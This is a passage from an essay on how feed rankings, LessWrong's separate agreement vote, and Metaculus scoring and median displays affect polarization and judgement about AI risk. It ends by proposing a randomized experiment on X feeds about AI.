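Diverse Approval is the closest to the method behind Community Notes, except that a language model predicted what each party would like. It had no significant effect on its own. The estimates for all five rankings were in the direction of less hostility, but the study was too small to tell the rankings apart. Combined, they reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the change Piccardi and colleagues produced by moving hostile posts.

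News knowledge didn't improve, even among people in the Add News group, whose feeds were up to 15% news. This is discouraging, because news knowledge was the team's closest measure of better-founded belief. But the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and it is hard to teach people much about an election that television already covers heavily. A feed might teach people more about AI, which gets less coverage elsewhere.

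The redesigned feeds had little commercial cost. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and 0.32 minutes a day more on X, though they described their experiences a little less favourably. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because it would then apply on phones too and change what people choose to write. Nobody has tested this yet, but some of the Challenge's team are building similar feeds for Bluesky.

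### Two votes on LessWrong

LessWrong added a separate agreement vote in 2022 to distinguish a comment's quality from its popularity. With a single vote, a low score can mean that a comment is badly argued or that most readers think its conclusion is wrong. A commenter with a careful minority view can't tell which, and the comment ranks lower either way. With two votes, a comment arguing that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction could have 40 karma and an agreement score of −25 and still appear near the top, because only karma affects the order.

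There doesn't seem to be any published test of whether this worked. A weak correlation between the two scores would suggest that readers can tell quality from agreement, but a strong one would be harder to interpret, since good arguments ought to persuade people. The forum could offer the second vote in a random half of its discussions and ask outside judges whether well-argued dissent ranks higher there.

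Critics often argue that karma rewards the views a community already holds. Members earn karma by writing what other members like, and that karma gives their later votes more weight. If many established members joined because they feared AI, a newcomer who thinks the fear is misplaced will find it harder to earn karma.

The weights stop a crowd of new accounts from taking over the front page. LessWrong also sometimes rewards disagreement. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and Christiano answered with a long list of disagreements. Both posts are among the most upvoted in the forum's history. But Christiano was a respected member who also took the risk seriously, so his success is weak evidence of how an outsider who dismissed the risk would do.

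Bridging might not help much here. The software can detect approval across camps only if both camps vote, and people who think AI risk is nonsense have little reason to use LessWrong.

### Scoring forecasts and combining them

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus reward accuracy. Users give a probability for an event, and once the outcome is known, the site scores them. One of its scores for yes-or-no questions is

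score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect about 28 points on average. If she says 95% to sound more impressive, she can expect only about 8, because she loses so many points when she is wrong. On X, the exaggeration might have earned her more replies.

Scoring forecasts works for many questions about AI progress, though the wait for an answer can be long. It fails for extinction because nobody collects any points if AI kills everyone. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore give a probability close to zero, whatever she believes.

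Metaculus also displays the median of its users' forecasts. Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose 25 people forecast the date of human-level AI, and each is typically wrong by 10 years. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by only 2 years (10/√25). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone trusts the same graph, the average is typically wrong by about 7 years.

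Displaying the median forecast probably gives a newcomer a better estimate than she could make alone, but it also encourages her to copy it. Suppose five forecasters independently say 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2060, then see the median of 2034 and each move halfway towards it. The median is still 2034, but the range has shrunk from 31 years to about 16. Nobody has learned anything new about AI; the site has only repeated the existing evidence by showing the median. A reader who saw only the revised dates would again double count that evidence and think the experts were much surer.

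Experiments on simple factual questions have found that seeing other people's answers can both harm and improve judgement. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students to estimate quantities such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, five times in a row. Only some of them saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident.

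Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more hopeful result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They put 1,360 people into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. When everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' guesses, the group's average became more accurate, because people who started close to the truth tended to revise less. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 160 and 200, for an average of 150. If the first moves a tenth of the way to the average and the others move halfway, their new guesses are 96, 155 and 175, and the average falls to 142.

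When one person was connected to everybody else, the group's guesses moved towards that person's guess and improved only if it pulled them in the right direction. Discussion of AI timelines on X looks more like this arrangement, since Clarke's respondents repeatedly named the same few forecasters. It is also unclear whether people with accurate timelines stick to their estimates, as people with good guesses about sweets did, because stubbornness about AI may come from reputation as easily as from knowledge.

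A forecasting site can get much of the benefit of the median with less copying. Metaculus can hide the median for a while after a question opens, so that early forecasters have to form their own estimates. It could also ask every user for an estimate before showing the median, then publish the first and revised estimates separately, so that readers could see how much users agreed before they saw the median.

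### An experiment on feeds about AI

Researchers could test whether a redesigned feed improves judgement about AI by adapting the Challenge's browser extension. They would recruit X users who already see a fair number of posts about AI, since most people's feeds contain too few to rearrange. Each participant would first answer questions of four kinds:

- **P(doom):** her probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.
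- **Timelines:** the year by which AI is as likely as not to do a specified list of jobs.
- **Reasons:** her main reason for her P(doom) and the best argument against it, which graders would mark without knowing her group.
- **Knowledge:** 20 factual questions about current AI, plus probabilities for ten events that will be settled within a few months.

The extension would then randomly assign her to one of three feeds for three months. One group would keep X's usual ranking. A second would see posts about AI ranked by bridging, with leanings learned from people's opinions about AI rather than their politics. The third would also keep X's ranking, but a small panel under each forecast would show the median and range of independent expert forecasts. Everyone would answer the questions again at the end of the three months and six months after their feeds returned to normal, with new events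 to predict each time.

A single survey would again need about 1,600 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Surveying the same people before and after would reduce this to about 800 per group if their two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7 (1,600 × (1 − 0.7²)). Only 40% of the Challenge's participants completed its final survey, so the researchers should recruit about 6,000 people. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the original call for entries, put the cost of testing one ranking at about $50,000. The Challenge had about 1,400 people per ranking, so a study of 6,000 might cost a little over $200,000, plus the software.

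An experiment of this size would miss effects as small as the Challenge's 0.027 standard deviations, because detecting them would take about 11,000 people per group. It would also include too few AI researchers to analyse separately, and it couldn't show how authors would write if everyone's feed changed.

The four kinds of answer have to be read together. If people moved their timelines towards the median after seeing the panel but couldn't give any new reason for the change, they were probably copying. If the bridging feed lowered P(doom) without improving factual knowledge or short-term forecasts, it would have changed beliefs without making them better founded. The design would still have succeeded if people on both sides learned more facts, predicted the ten events more accurately and described their opponents' arguments fairly, but remained as far apart on P(doom) as before, because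 people can understand each other and still hold different theories about what a superintelligence would do.
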